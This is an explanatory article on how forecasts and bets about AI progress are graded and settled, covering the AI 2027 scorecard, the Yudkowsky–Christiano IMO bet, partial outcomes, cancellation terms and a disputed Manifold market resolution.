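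The AI Futures Project graded most of its descriptive predictions as on pace, but these grades left more room for interpretation than the numerical ones. *AI 2027* described coding agents that take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The group didn't find especially heavy use of either, but thought the prediction correct in spirit because people were letting agents work more independently. A reader asked how predictions about "Agent-1", the scenario's fictional AI, could be mostly correct when no real system could yet do tasks as long as the group's graph required. The numerical grades are easier to trust because the group published them in a spreadsheet anyone can check, and because 65% isn't a flattering figure.

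### Planning for a dispute

Naming a backup judge is probably the simplest precaution. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with Michael Vassar on the same olympiad, in which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz would rule only if the two bettors disagreed. Yudkowsky and Christiano did not name a backup judge. When a trader on Manifold asked about edge cases, Yudkowsky replied that he expected he and Christiano would work it out. He may well have been right, but they never had to settle a hard case.

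Bettors can also agree in advance whether the exact wording or the spirit of the terms decides the bet. A trader on Manifold feared that one of the two men would say he had lost on the wording but been right in spirit, which would have left the market with no clear answer. A workable rule is that the wording decides who gets paid unless both sides agree to set it aside. They can still publish their views on the spirit of the terms, as Cotra did, without reopening the bet.

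Detailed criteria are most convincing if they appear before the results. Christiano wrote his more than three years after making the bet, but before he could know whom they would help. Graders can make a similar commitment about future evidence. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to explain that evidence away later.

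Some predictions turn out partly right, and a single verdict of right or wrong hides this. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, had graded 69 of its own forecasts by 2026 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half, and 67% if they count in full. One partial hit was a forecast about the backlash against data centres. Data centres did become a campaign issue, but the report had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results.

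Bets can have partial outcomes too. If an AI's proofs were hard to grade, Christiano was prepared to settle at his own probability that the proofs would have earned a gold medal. In a bet for money, a 60% probability could pay 60% of the pot. This is fairer than rounding up to a win, but it gives the judge more discretion, and the two sides may argue over the percentage as fiercely as they would have over a Yes or No verdict.

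The last resort is to cancel the bet or market. Manifold closed a cash-prize version of its olympiad market without a winner because the criteria weren't good enough for cash prizes. Cancelling prevents a badly worded question from costing anybody money, but it also takes a win away from whoever was right and gives anyone about to lose a reason to find fault with the wording. The terms should therefore allow cancellation only after specific events. Caplan and Barnett's terms, for example, cancel their bet if more than four exams need replacing.

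A judge who publishes reasons gives the losers something specific to dispute. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to No on July 29. A trader objected that researchers had just got a gold-level result from a model that was already public. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times, and that people who know the answers can unintentionally steer a model towards them. He also named a test that would prove him wrong, and promised to pay everyone who had bet on Yes twice what they would have won if it was met. Someone would have to find a way of prompting the old models that earned gold on the 2025 problems, and the identical method would then have to earn gold or nearly so on the 2026 problems.
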